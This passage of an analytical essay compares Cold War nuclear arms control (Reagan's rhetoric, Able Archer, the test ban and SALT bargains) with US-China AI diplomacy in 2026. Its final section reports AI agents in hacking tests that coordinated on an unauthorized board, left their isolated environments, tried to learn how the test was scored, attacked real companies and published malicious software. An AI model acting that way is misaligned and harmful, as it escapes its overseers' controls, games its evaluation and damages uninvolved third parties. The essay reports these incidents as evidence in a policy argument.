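Reagan turned to the common danger only at the end of his speech. He called reliance on mutual threats "a sad commentary on the human condition" and asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. Kennedy had described a danger that neither country could escape without the other, but Reagan proposed a missile shield that the United States could build by itself. He admitted that others might see a shield combined with offensive missiles as aggressive. He shared the Palme Commission's dislike of deterrence but not its belief that safety required the adversary's help.

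In the same address Reagan claimed that Soviet negotiators would not be at the table in Geneva without the planned American missiles in Europe. That November the first missiles arrived and the Soviets walked out. They returned in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, so Reagan could still say he had been right. His claim was hard to disprove because he could treat Soviet negotiation as evidence that pressure was working and Soviet refusal as evidence that more was needed.

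### Different words for different listeners

Leaders also spoke of rivalry to one audience and of common danger to another. On 26 June 1963, sixteen days after his speech at American University, Kennedy told a huge crowd in West Berlin that anyone who thought the West could work with the Communists should come to Berlin. He was about to send negotiators to Moscow to work with the Soviets. Later that day, at a university in the city, he said that the great powers had to work together to preserve the human race.

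Reagan used his harshest language of 1983 in a speech to evangelicals in Florida. He gave a milder speech from the White House in January 1984, at ten in the morning, when it was afternoon in Western Europe and evening in Moscow. He offered arms cuts and rejected the Soviet system in both speeches, which makes them more alike than their reputations suggest. In 1984, however, he spent much more time on the offers, dropped the talk of evil and quoted Kennedy on common interests.

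A rival hears both the hostile and the friendly versions of a leader's message, and may not believe the friendly one. Soviet officials had read Reagan's Florida speech, and had no reason to assume that his friendlier words the following January expressed his real view. A leader can reduce this doubt by backing the friendlier words with action, as Kennedy did when he limited American nuclear tests.

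### Whether the war scare of 1983 changed American policy

Between these two speeches, the superpowers went through one of the tensest autumns of the Cold War. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was preparing to deploy its new missiles. In November, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians often date the exercise from 2 to 11 November, but a letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) corrects this to 7 to 11 November, based on an American air force report.

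The alarming account of the Able Archer exercise relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), he said that on the night of 8 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe asking for any sign of a surprise attack. Soviet intelligence had run a programme called RYaN to look for such signs since 1981. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland also went on alert. In a memorandum now in the National Security Archive, William Casey, the director of the CIA, later warned Reagan that Soviet military measures had been costly enough to seem genuine. A State Department document in the same collection records that American officials removed every mention of Able Archer from an intelligence estimate before giving it to NATO, so the allies who had taken part in the exercise didn't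 learn how Moscow had reacted.

The historian Simon Miles disputes the alarming account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He finds that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that Warsaw Pact officers watched the exercise calmly. In *Article Review 1024* (2021), Torigian begins his review of Miles's article by recalling other famous Cold War stories that are probably false, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

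American officials disagreed, at the time and afterwards, about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger of war. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the same events and thought the agencies had been too confident. The telegrams and alerts show that some Soviet officers took precautions, but not that the leadership was close to ordering an attack, which Miles's evidence makes unlikely.

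Even if Moscow was calm, the scare could have changed American policy if Reagan believed Soviet leaders were afraid. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan's policy changed before Gorbachev came to power. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, she contrasts two speeches. On 31 October 1983, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam described the Soviet Union as the greatest possible threat to American and global security. On 16 January 1984, Reagan stressed common interests. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Fischer attributes the change to Reagan's growing awareness that confrontation could get out of control and end in nuclear war.

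Reagan's diary gives her some support. On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them, without being soft on them. The next day a small group of his advisers discussed the need for a speech to clarify policy towards Moscow, and Jack Matlock, the White House expert on the Soviet Union, began drafting it that month (the State Department's history of the speech). The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* describes two other influences from about that time. Officials briefed Reagan on the nuclear war plans and told him that even a war the United States could win would kill at least 60 million people. In October he had also privately watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

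But some of what Fischer explains had begun earlier. Reagan said in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and his administration's written policy of January 1983 included both pressure on Moscow and negotiation with it. In October 1983, before Able Archer, Reagan told his secretary of state that perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* connects this remark to the mass protests against the new missiles in Europe.

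The January speech also fits more than one explanation. In the text published by the Reagan Library (1984), Reagan called talk of an increased danger of conflict "understandable but profoundly mistaken", arguing that American rearmament had made the world safer. A president might say this to calm people whether or not he privately feared a war. In his diary that evening, Reagan wrote that he and his advisers had designed the speech to counter Soviet propaganda that they were not sincere about peace. West Germany's foreign minister reportedly danced for joy when he read it. The official Soviet news agency, TASS, dismissed it as the known American position. That criticism had some basis on arms control, since Reagan offered to return to the talks but made no major new proposal.

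Fear probably affected how urgently Reagan sought contact and how he spoke to Moscow. There is much less evidence that it changed what he was prepared to give up. The large agreements came after Gorbachev took power, and Moscow made most of the concessions in them.

### The sentence agreed at Geneva

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. By then Gorbachev had absorbed the idea of common security, partly through Soviet advisers who knew the Palme Commission's work. In their joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), they acknowledged that "serious differences remain", then agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also declared that neither country would seek military superiority.

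Reagan had been using almost the same sentence about nuclear war since 1982, so agreeing to it was easy for him. The promise not to seek military superiority was more demanding, and the two governments disagreed about what it required. Gorbachev saw the American missile shield as an attempt to gain superiority, while Reagan saw it as a way to escape the nuclear danger.

The statement also covered subjects where cooperation was easier, including fusion energy, cancer research and new consulates. The leaders welcomed safety measures for air routes over the North Pacific, where the Soviet fighter had shot down the airliner two years earlier.

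At home each leader stressed what his supporters wanted to hear. Gorbachev repeatedly cited the sentence about nuclear war and played down the quarrel over missile defence, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had kept his missile defence programme and pressed Gorbachev on human rights. Neither account was false, and both helped the leaders continue the talks. The two had also agreed to speed up negotiations and, in principle, to halve their nuclear arms, so people could soon judge them by their actions too.

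In Washington in December 1987, at the summit where they signed the INF Treaty, Reagan and Gorbachev repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (*Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). Presidents Biden and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung). Eight months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert to warn off the West. Trump, Xi and Putin endorsed the sentence again in November 2026. Leaders can evidently agree with it while doing very different things, so their agreement is weak evidence of their policies unless they attach limits or talks to it.

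### Why rivalry usually displaces the common danger

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why governments so seldom act on threats to all of humanity. When leaders present an issue as a threat to everyone's survival, and not just their own nation's, scholars call this macrosecuritization. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Sears argues that macrosecuritization depends on agreement among the great powers. They usually fail to agree, because each government can also describe the same danger as a matter of national security, and rival governments tend to favor that description.

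The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was a plan that the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" and proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments said atomic war threatened civilization, but each suspected the other of using its timetable to gain an advantage, and the plan failed.

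Reagan's television address suggests that rivalry also outweighs a common danger because a rival's threat is easier to show. He could show a photograph of Soviet helicopters in Nicaragua and give the number of missiles, but there are no photographs of an accidental war that has not happened. A defence ministry can also use fear of a rival to justify a budget request, while few departments have as clear an interest in a shared danger.

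Fear of a catastrophe can strengthen the case for racing. If a technology might determine who survives, a government may conclude that it must build it first. The more frightening the technology, the more persuasive this argument is to people who trust their own government but not its rival.

Sears's argument explains well why the Baruch Plan failed and why no later plan for abolishing nuclear weapons succeeded. It explains less about the test ban, the ABM Treaty or the rules for ships at sea, where leaders accepted limits while the rivalry continued. If success means measures as large as the threat, these agreements failed, because thousands of weapons remained. But they reduced fallout and made some dangerous mistakes less likely, and leaders reached them without first persuading anyone to stop thinking of the Soviet Union as an enemy. Whether "usually" is right therefore depends partly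 on how much a government has to do before its action counts.

### What leaders said about AI in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has described the danger in quite different ways. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", and ranked it above safety and job losses. He claimed that the Chinese were willing to talk about AI only because the United States was ahead. Reagan had explained in much the same way why Soviet negotiators were in Geneva. Like Reagan, Bessent concluded that the United States had to keep its lead.

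In early September, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, Bessent said that if China won the AI race there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He used the language of shared catastrophe to describe a Chinese victory, which is a clear case of the rival taking the place of the common danger, as Sears described. Later that month the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents, and Bessent was naming "uncontrollable agents" among the dangers to discuss.

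On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a group that promotes contact between the two countries, that the AI dialogue was a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries and spoke of reconciling competition with responsibility. Of his three statements, this comes closest to Kennedy's speech, because he treated both the rivalry and the shared danger as real.

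Audience and timing probably both influenced what he said each time. He gave the November speech about a week before a summit, when a verbal attack on China would have been awkward. His statements therefore can't show whether he changed his mind.

Donald Trump has used neither frame consistently. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful" (VOA). He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In September, after agreeing to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader who thinks this way can accept warnings about accidents but would struggle to accept a limit that slowed American companies.

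When Trump met Xi Jinping, he talked more about friendship than about common danger. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes him as saying, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." That assurance holds only while both men are in office, whereas Kennedy's argument from self-interest would apply to any Soviet government.

Xi spoke of managing differences and of finding the right way for two major countries to get along. According to China's account of the meeting, he also called for guarding together against AI's risks and keeping the technology under human control. This came much closer to describing AI as a shared danger than anything Bessent said in June. But it also suited China's position in the race, because a country that is behind, or that Washington believes to be behind, loses less by proposing caution. A joint effort would also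 confirm China's equal rank with the United States. The Chinese foreign ministry had earlier called the two countries the "two leading AI powers", and Soviet leaders had valued the same recognition of equal rank in the agreements of 1972.

Xi speaks of rivalry less directly, and mostly at home. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he called for China to become self-reliant in AI and master advanced chips, and also warned of unprecedented risks. Like Khrushchev, he can speak of coexistence abroad while urging his own country to catch up.

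Only the appeals to human control come close to a commitment about what either side will do, and the understanding on military AI is still too vague to show what either would give up. Neither leader has made a promise like Kennedy's to hold back as long as others did. They also haven't jointly stated that a race to build the most capable AI can't be won, and Bessent has told American audiences that the United States must win it.

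### How much such messages move the public

An early survey experiment tested both ways of talking about AI. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned respondents to four groups. One read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, another that an arms race would be dangerous, and a third that AI should serve all humanity. The control group read only that an AI arms race might be starting.

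Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the country should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing with both. The messages barely changed their answers, although respondents who had read about the dangers of a race agreed more with cooperation than with military investment.

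Respondents answered more than four years before ChatGPT was released, when few of them had used anything like today's systems. They also read a short text instead of hearing a president they trusted or disliked. Still, many seem to have supported both competition and cooperation, much as Kennedy asked Americans to do in 1963.

In a newer set of experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of catastrophe pushes out other concerns about AI. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about nearer problems such as bias and misinformation. They did not test concern about rivalry with China. The result might be different there, because a reader can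 fear both bias and catastrophe without having to choose between them, while limits on AI may mean giving up part of a lead over China.

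## How limits were sold at home, and what experts contributed

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and during the Cold War many senators were reluctant to vote for an arms agreement that the military opposed. Kennedy and Nixon won the military's support partly by promising to keep building and testing weapons that their agreements did not cover. Brezhnev had no independent legislature to persuade, but he seems to have made a similar bargain with his generals.

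### What Kennedy promised for the test ban

In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that a ban on all nuclear tests would endanger the country unless inspectors could visit Soviet territory. In July they considered a narrower ban that would still allow underground tests, and decided that it did not require such visits, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963). The exception for underground tests removed the inspections that worried Moscow and let the weapons laboratories continue their work. American, Soviet and British negotiators then agreed on a text in only 12 days, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts.

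The Chiefs still saw military disadvantages in the treaty. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 12 August, they judged that the Soviet Union was probably ahead in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up under the treaty, while Soviet scientists could probably catch up in small weapons by testing underground. The Chiefs supported the treaty anyway, mainly for political reasons. They hoped it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, which they called "a further division of our enemy".

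They worried most about "euphoria" in the West, which might make voters and allies unwilling to keep paying for defence. To prevent this, they asked for four safeguards:

1. A comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests.
2. Modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly.
4. Better ways of detecting violations.

Kennedy accepted all four. At the suggestion of the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, he repeated them in a *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), promising that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward". He also assured senators that the treaty would not mean recognizing East Germany or restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, the latter a point former president Eisenhower had raised. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of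 Defense*, Gilpatric gave Senate Armed Services Committee chairman Richard Russell a top secret annex on the tests planned for the coming year.

Russell voted against the treaty anyway. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 to 19, 14 more votes than it needed. Kennedy might have won with fewer promises, but if the Chiefs had opposed the treaty, many more senators could have voted with Russell. The United States then carried out roughly 700 underground tests before it stopped testing in 1992.

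### The new weapons that came with SALT I

Nixon's Joint Chiefs were harder to win over. According to Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (2013), they adjusted "slowly and reluctantly" to his new policies and thought the Soviet Union was gaining strategic advantages. Michael Krepon writes in *SALT's Rise and Fall* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the Chiefs' chairman, gave SALT I support that was "predicated upon" money for new weapons, including the Trident missile submarine, a new bomber and cruise missiles. Laird told senators that "peace cannot be bought cheaply". In *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film critical of the agreements, Moorer says he supported SALT I because of Nixon's firm commitment to modernize American forces.

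The administration could also argue that the United States gave up very little in SALT I. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a set of briefing points from May 1972, explain that the agreement interrupted the Soviet build-up without affecting American multiple warheads or the planned submarine.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who wanted strong defences, objected that the freeze allowed the Soviet Union more missiles. His amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. A Baltimore Sun editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) describes the administration backing him to calm hard-line critics. The Senate added the amendment by 56 votes to 35, then approved the agreement by 88 to 2. In the same resolution, *Public Law 92-448* (1972), Congress endorsed the promise in the Basic Principles not to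 seek unilateral advantage, so members could later hold Moscow to it.

Jackson's demand for equal limits shaped the next round of talks. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. This met Jackson's demand, but he then complained, with some justice, that the limits were too high.

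### How Brezhnev managed his military

Most of what we know about Soviet bargaining comes from the memories of officials, many of whom favoured the talks. They describe a military that controlled information about Soviet weapons. At an early SALT session, a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss those weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, who weren't cleared for the information.

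Brezhnev had supervised the missile industry in the 1950s and knew many of its leaders. He assigned a small commission under Dmitri Ustinov, the party secretary for defence industry, to prepare the Soviet positions for the talks. The defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the KGB all took part, so they could settle many disputes before the Politburo met, and the military shared responsibility for the result. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, distrusted the talks, and in 1973 Brezhnev brought him into the Politburo.

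Brezhnev also let the generals keep building weapons. Nixon told reporters in June 1972 that Brezhnev had made clear he would go ahead with those the agreement did not limit. By 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying new land-based missiles, many with multiple warheads.

Brezhnev sometimes overruled his generals. At Vladivostok he dropped the demand that American aircraft based in Europe count towards the ceiling. Grechko objected, and Ambassador Dobrynin later recalled that the two men argued loudly by telephone before Brezhnev got his way.

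Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, suggests why Brezhnev had to work like this. In a democracy, a hawk, meaning a leader who favours confrontation, can persuade voters to accept peace because they know less than he does and assume he would not offer it without good reason. The officials around a dictator are usually well informed, so a hawkish reputation gives him no extra power to persuade them. Goldfien therefore expects doves, who favour compromise, to do better than hawks at making peace in autocracies. He tests this on Reagan with Gorbachev and on Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Both pairs fit the theory, since in each a democratic hawk made peace with an autocratic dove. But because both succeeded, they can't show how often such pairs fail.

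### Why doves pay more for a treaty

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that dovish presidents can get arms treaties through the Senate, but have to make larger concessions than hawks to do so. Their argument qualifies the saying that only Nixon could go to China.

Their formal model gives each politician the payoff

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values gains abroad compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a higher g. Suppose both countries spend 25%. A politician with a g of 1 would keep spending at 25%. One with a g of 0.49 would prefer to cut it to 10%, even if the rival stayed at 25%.

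This makes it hard for a dovish president to convince the Senate. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 60% chance that Moscow will keep a treaty, and the president has better information. If the president is a hawk who would sign only a safe treaty, the senator can conclude from his signature that the treaty is safe. But if the president is a dove who would have signed whatever his information showed, the senator learns nothing from his signature and still puts the chance at 60%.

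A dovish president can overcome this by winning the support of a hawkish senator who understands weapons, usually by agreeing to spend more on defence in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement can reassure other senators even if they know about the deal, because a hawk would demand more for endorsing a dangerous treaty than a safe one. If the hawk demands little, that suggests the treaty is safe.

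Kreps and colleagues then compare two pairs of agreements. Each pair has one agreement made under a Republican president and one under a Democrat, with similar terms and international conditions. The later pair is the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START.

| Agreement | President | What he offered at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | New submarine and bomber, which he already wanted | 88–2 |
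| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence spending growth of about 4%, up from 3% | None |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush | No large concessions | Unanimous |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | Major modernization of nuclear forces | 71–26 |

Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, which made him look soft on defence and undid part of the bargain behind SALT I. To get SALT II through the Senate, he needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator respected on military matters, who wanted defence spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan two weeks later, and he stopped seeking a vote on the treaty. According to Kreps and colleagues, ratification was still within reach before the invasion.

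That claim is impossible to test, and Nunn had signed another letter of complaint after Carter's offer. The comparison with Nixon also depends on what he would have done without SALT I. Henry Kissinger later said the military had asked for what the administration was "determined to do anyway." Kissinger had an interest in saying so, but Nixon had requested extra money for Trident before the agreement.

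Partisanship could also explain much of the difference. Republicans may resist treaties from Democratic presidents simply to deny them a success, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that this motive is hard to distinguish from hawkishness. Such offers also don't always win votes. Obama's was aimed largely at Senator Jon Kyl, who still voted against New START.

### What scientists achieved

American and Soviet scientists could discuss proposals before their governments were ready to commit to them. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, they suggested monitoring a test ban with sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes". Khrushchev took up the proposal that December, telling Kennedy he would accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, so the proposal did not lead to a complete ban.

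In January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued at a Pugwash meeting in India that the superpowers should limit missile defence, more than three years before McNamara made the same case to Kosygin at Glassboro. Most of the Soviet scientists were unconvinced at first, but the discussion continued at smaller Soviet-American meetings. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, which showed that Moscow would let foreigners monitor its tests from close by.

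In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler explained this influence as the work of an epistemic community, a group of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960, and several of them joined or advised Kennedy's administration. Officials adopted some of their ideas, which then reached Soviet experts through meetings and negotiations. By the time of the ABM Treaty, the two sides had enough of a common language to bargain.

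Adler's account explains where the ideas came from better than why governments accepted them. Laird, for example, backed strict limits on missile defence because of Congress rather than the theory. Experts also disagreed about the test ban. In August 1963 the physicist Edward Teller told senators that it would harm American security, while Kennedy's scientific advisers helped ease concerns about it. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation* credits government scientists with measuring fallout and explaining it to the president. They could establish how much fallout a test produced, but deciding whether stopping it justified the military drawbacks was a political judgement.

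Joseph Nye, another political scientist, asked in 1987 what the two governments had learned. In simple learning, a government uses new information to change its methods but keeps its goals. In complex learning, it recognizes that its goals conflict and sets new priorities. He found that the two governments agreed more about how destructive nuclear weapons were, and about the dangers of losing control of them or letting them spread, than about which forces each side should build.

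Nye's distinction between simple and complex learning fits the test ban well. Moving tests underground to avoid fallout required only simple learning, and the safeguards protected the goal of building better weapons. Complex learning would have meant accepting that some of those weapons made the country less safe by threatening the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Some American officials believed this by 1972, but they did not get a ban on multiple warheads.

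### The Freeze movement of 1982

Black boxes and radar limits were hard for most voters to follow. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed a simpler idea, a freeze in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York for disarmament, many of them supporters of a freeze. That autumn voters approved the idea in eight of the nine states that held statewide votes on it.

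In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. In May 1983 it passed a weaker version by 278 to 149, but the Senate did not, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

The movement did make new weapons harder to sell without arms control. In 1983, moderate Democrats helped Reagan get money for the MX, a missile with ten warheads, after he promised more flexibility in the talks on long-range weapons. Kennedy had made the opposite trade, promising weapons work to win votes for a treaty. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles in silos, half as many as Reagan wanted.

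It's less clear that the Freeze changed Reagan's aims. He proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, as the movement was growing, but he had long disliked nuclear deterrence. Public pressure probably affected the timing and made it more damaging for him to look uninterested in talks.

### Whether these bargains fed the arms race

Krepon argues that the American and Soviet weapons programmes accompanying SALT I cancelled out its constraints. A 1972 critique, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) republished, argued instead that the agreements must be unsatisfactory by themselves if Laird and the Chiefs accepted them only with new weapons. The test ban is open to a similar complaint, because weapons designers used underground tests to develop warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

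The best reply is that most of the weapons would have been built anyway. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes strong pressure on both sides to end an earlier pause in testing, years before anyone wrote the safeguards. Without the treaty, designers would probably have continued testing in the atmosphere as well as underground. The bargain at least stopped most of the fallout, although France and China did not sign and went on to test in the atmosphere.

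This reply works less well when the bargain itself caused the spending. Carter did not want the increase Nunn demanded, and Obama might have modernized less without New START. In those cases, it matters which weapons the president offered. Trident submarines made a first strike less tempting, while extra warheads on missiles in silos made one more tempting. By the logic of arms control, a president who has to trade weapons for votes should choose ones that can survive an attack, although senators may care more about which state will build them.

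### Experts and trade-offs in 2026

Some AI scientists have held meetings like those of Pugwash. In Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They could not bind their governments, and they did not settle how to check compliance.

In October 2026, experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington discussed more modest technical exchanges. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state press, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested working together on tests for loss of control. Researchers could compare ways to test systems that behave differently when they recognize a test, and ways to build enclosed environments that contain them. This could improve safety before either government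 accepted a limit, much as work on earthquake detectors came before a test ban. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted the talks to stay official because Chinese participants need approval from the top. Soviet scientists had also needed approval from their leaders.

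In July 2026 employees of AI companies wrote a letter of their own. Like the weapons scientists of 1963, they know things about the technology that most legislators do not. If the ratification study is right, support for limits is most convincing when it comes from someone who would normally oppose them. A senator who favours rapid development would therefore learn more from hearing support for limits from an engineer who shares that view, or who would lose money in a slowdown, than from a long-standing campaigner.

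The chip rule announced three days before the Shenzhen summit somewhat resembles the older bargains. It restricts exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Buyers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is leading the AI talks with China while his department helps to tighten the restrictions. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China*.

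This is only a parallel, because there is no public evidence that anyone backed the AI talks in return for the rule, and the two governments have not agreed on a limit that would need such backing. The timing also has simpler explanations. The Commerce Department had promised since early 2025 to replace an older chip rule, and it faced reports that it had ignored smuggling. The head of Nvidia had just lost his job over a scandal involving a Singapore company that rents out chips. Bessent had also challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Nor did Trump sound like he was using the rule to win over hawks. On the day of the announcement, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", as quoted in Head Topics' *Trump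 and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Trump also might not be able to sell an agreement as Nixon did. Nixon had built his career on opposing communism. Trump has fought a trade war with China, but he calls Xi a friend, and an analyst quoted by Head Topics thinks Beijing sees him as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If senators see him the same way, his signature will reassure them less than Nixon's did.

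The rival also reacts differently. Kreps and colleagues find little sign that Moscow objected to the defence increases Carter and Obama offered to win support for their treaties, but China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The rule takes computing power away from Chinese companies, whereas a new American submarine took nothing directly from the Soviet Union. If the president used such restrictions to win votes in Washington, China could refuse to agree to the limit itself.

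## Which Cold War conditions hold for advanced AI

American and Soviet leaders accepted limits under conditions that may not recur. Both sides believed in the nuclear danger and had seen it demonstrated, and after a time neither expected to escape it by winning. Their forces were roughly equal, and each could see most of what the other was building. Few states had nuclear weapons, and governments controlled all of them. The technology changed slowly enough for diplomats to follow. None of these seven conditions held perfectly in the Cold War, so they don't have to hold perfectly for advanced AI either.

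### Belief in the danger

In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war would mean the end of world civilization. His colleagues made him retract this within weeks, because communists were supposed to believe that only capitalism would perish. By the 1960s leaders on both sides spoke freely of the danger. Finke notes that Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of the Cuban crisis ending in nuclear war had been at least one in three.

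In his proposal for limiting AI training, Finke assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He points out that leading AI figures in the United States and China signed a 2023 statement to this effect, and that governments willing to negotiate a limit would probably agree with them. But the scientists gave up nothing by signing, and it is unclear whether governments will ever be willing to negotiate.

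Experts also disagree much more about AI than they did about the bomb. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that some see AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. With nuclear weapons, he argues, "you basically knew what you were dealing with".

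In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University describes a danger that both countries share. He fears that military AI will leave commanders less time to think, mislead them with bad data, and make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. He warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". The loss of control he describes is mainly a battle that escalates faster than people can manage, a more familiar danger than an AI system that escapes its makers.

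Both governments accept that AI can cause serious accidents and help terrorists, but there is little sign that either thinks a catastrophe is likely enough to justify giving up an advantage. This condition therefore holds only in part, and in the earlier payoff example one government's doubt was enough to start a race.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, which proved that the weapons worked. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The test did much to start the campaign that led to the test ban.

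The closest equivalent for AI began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

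These incidents showed that agents could coordinate, leave their test environment and attack strangers without anyone asking them to. But the agents were taking hacking tests, so they were already trying to break into something, and they did little lasting damage. The break-ins resemble the Bikini test more than Hiroshima because they showed that experts had misjudged the technology they were handling.

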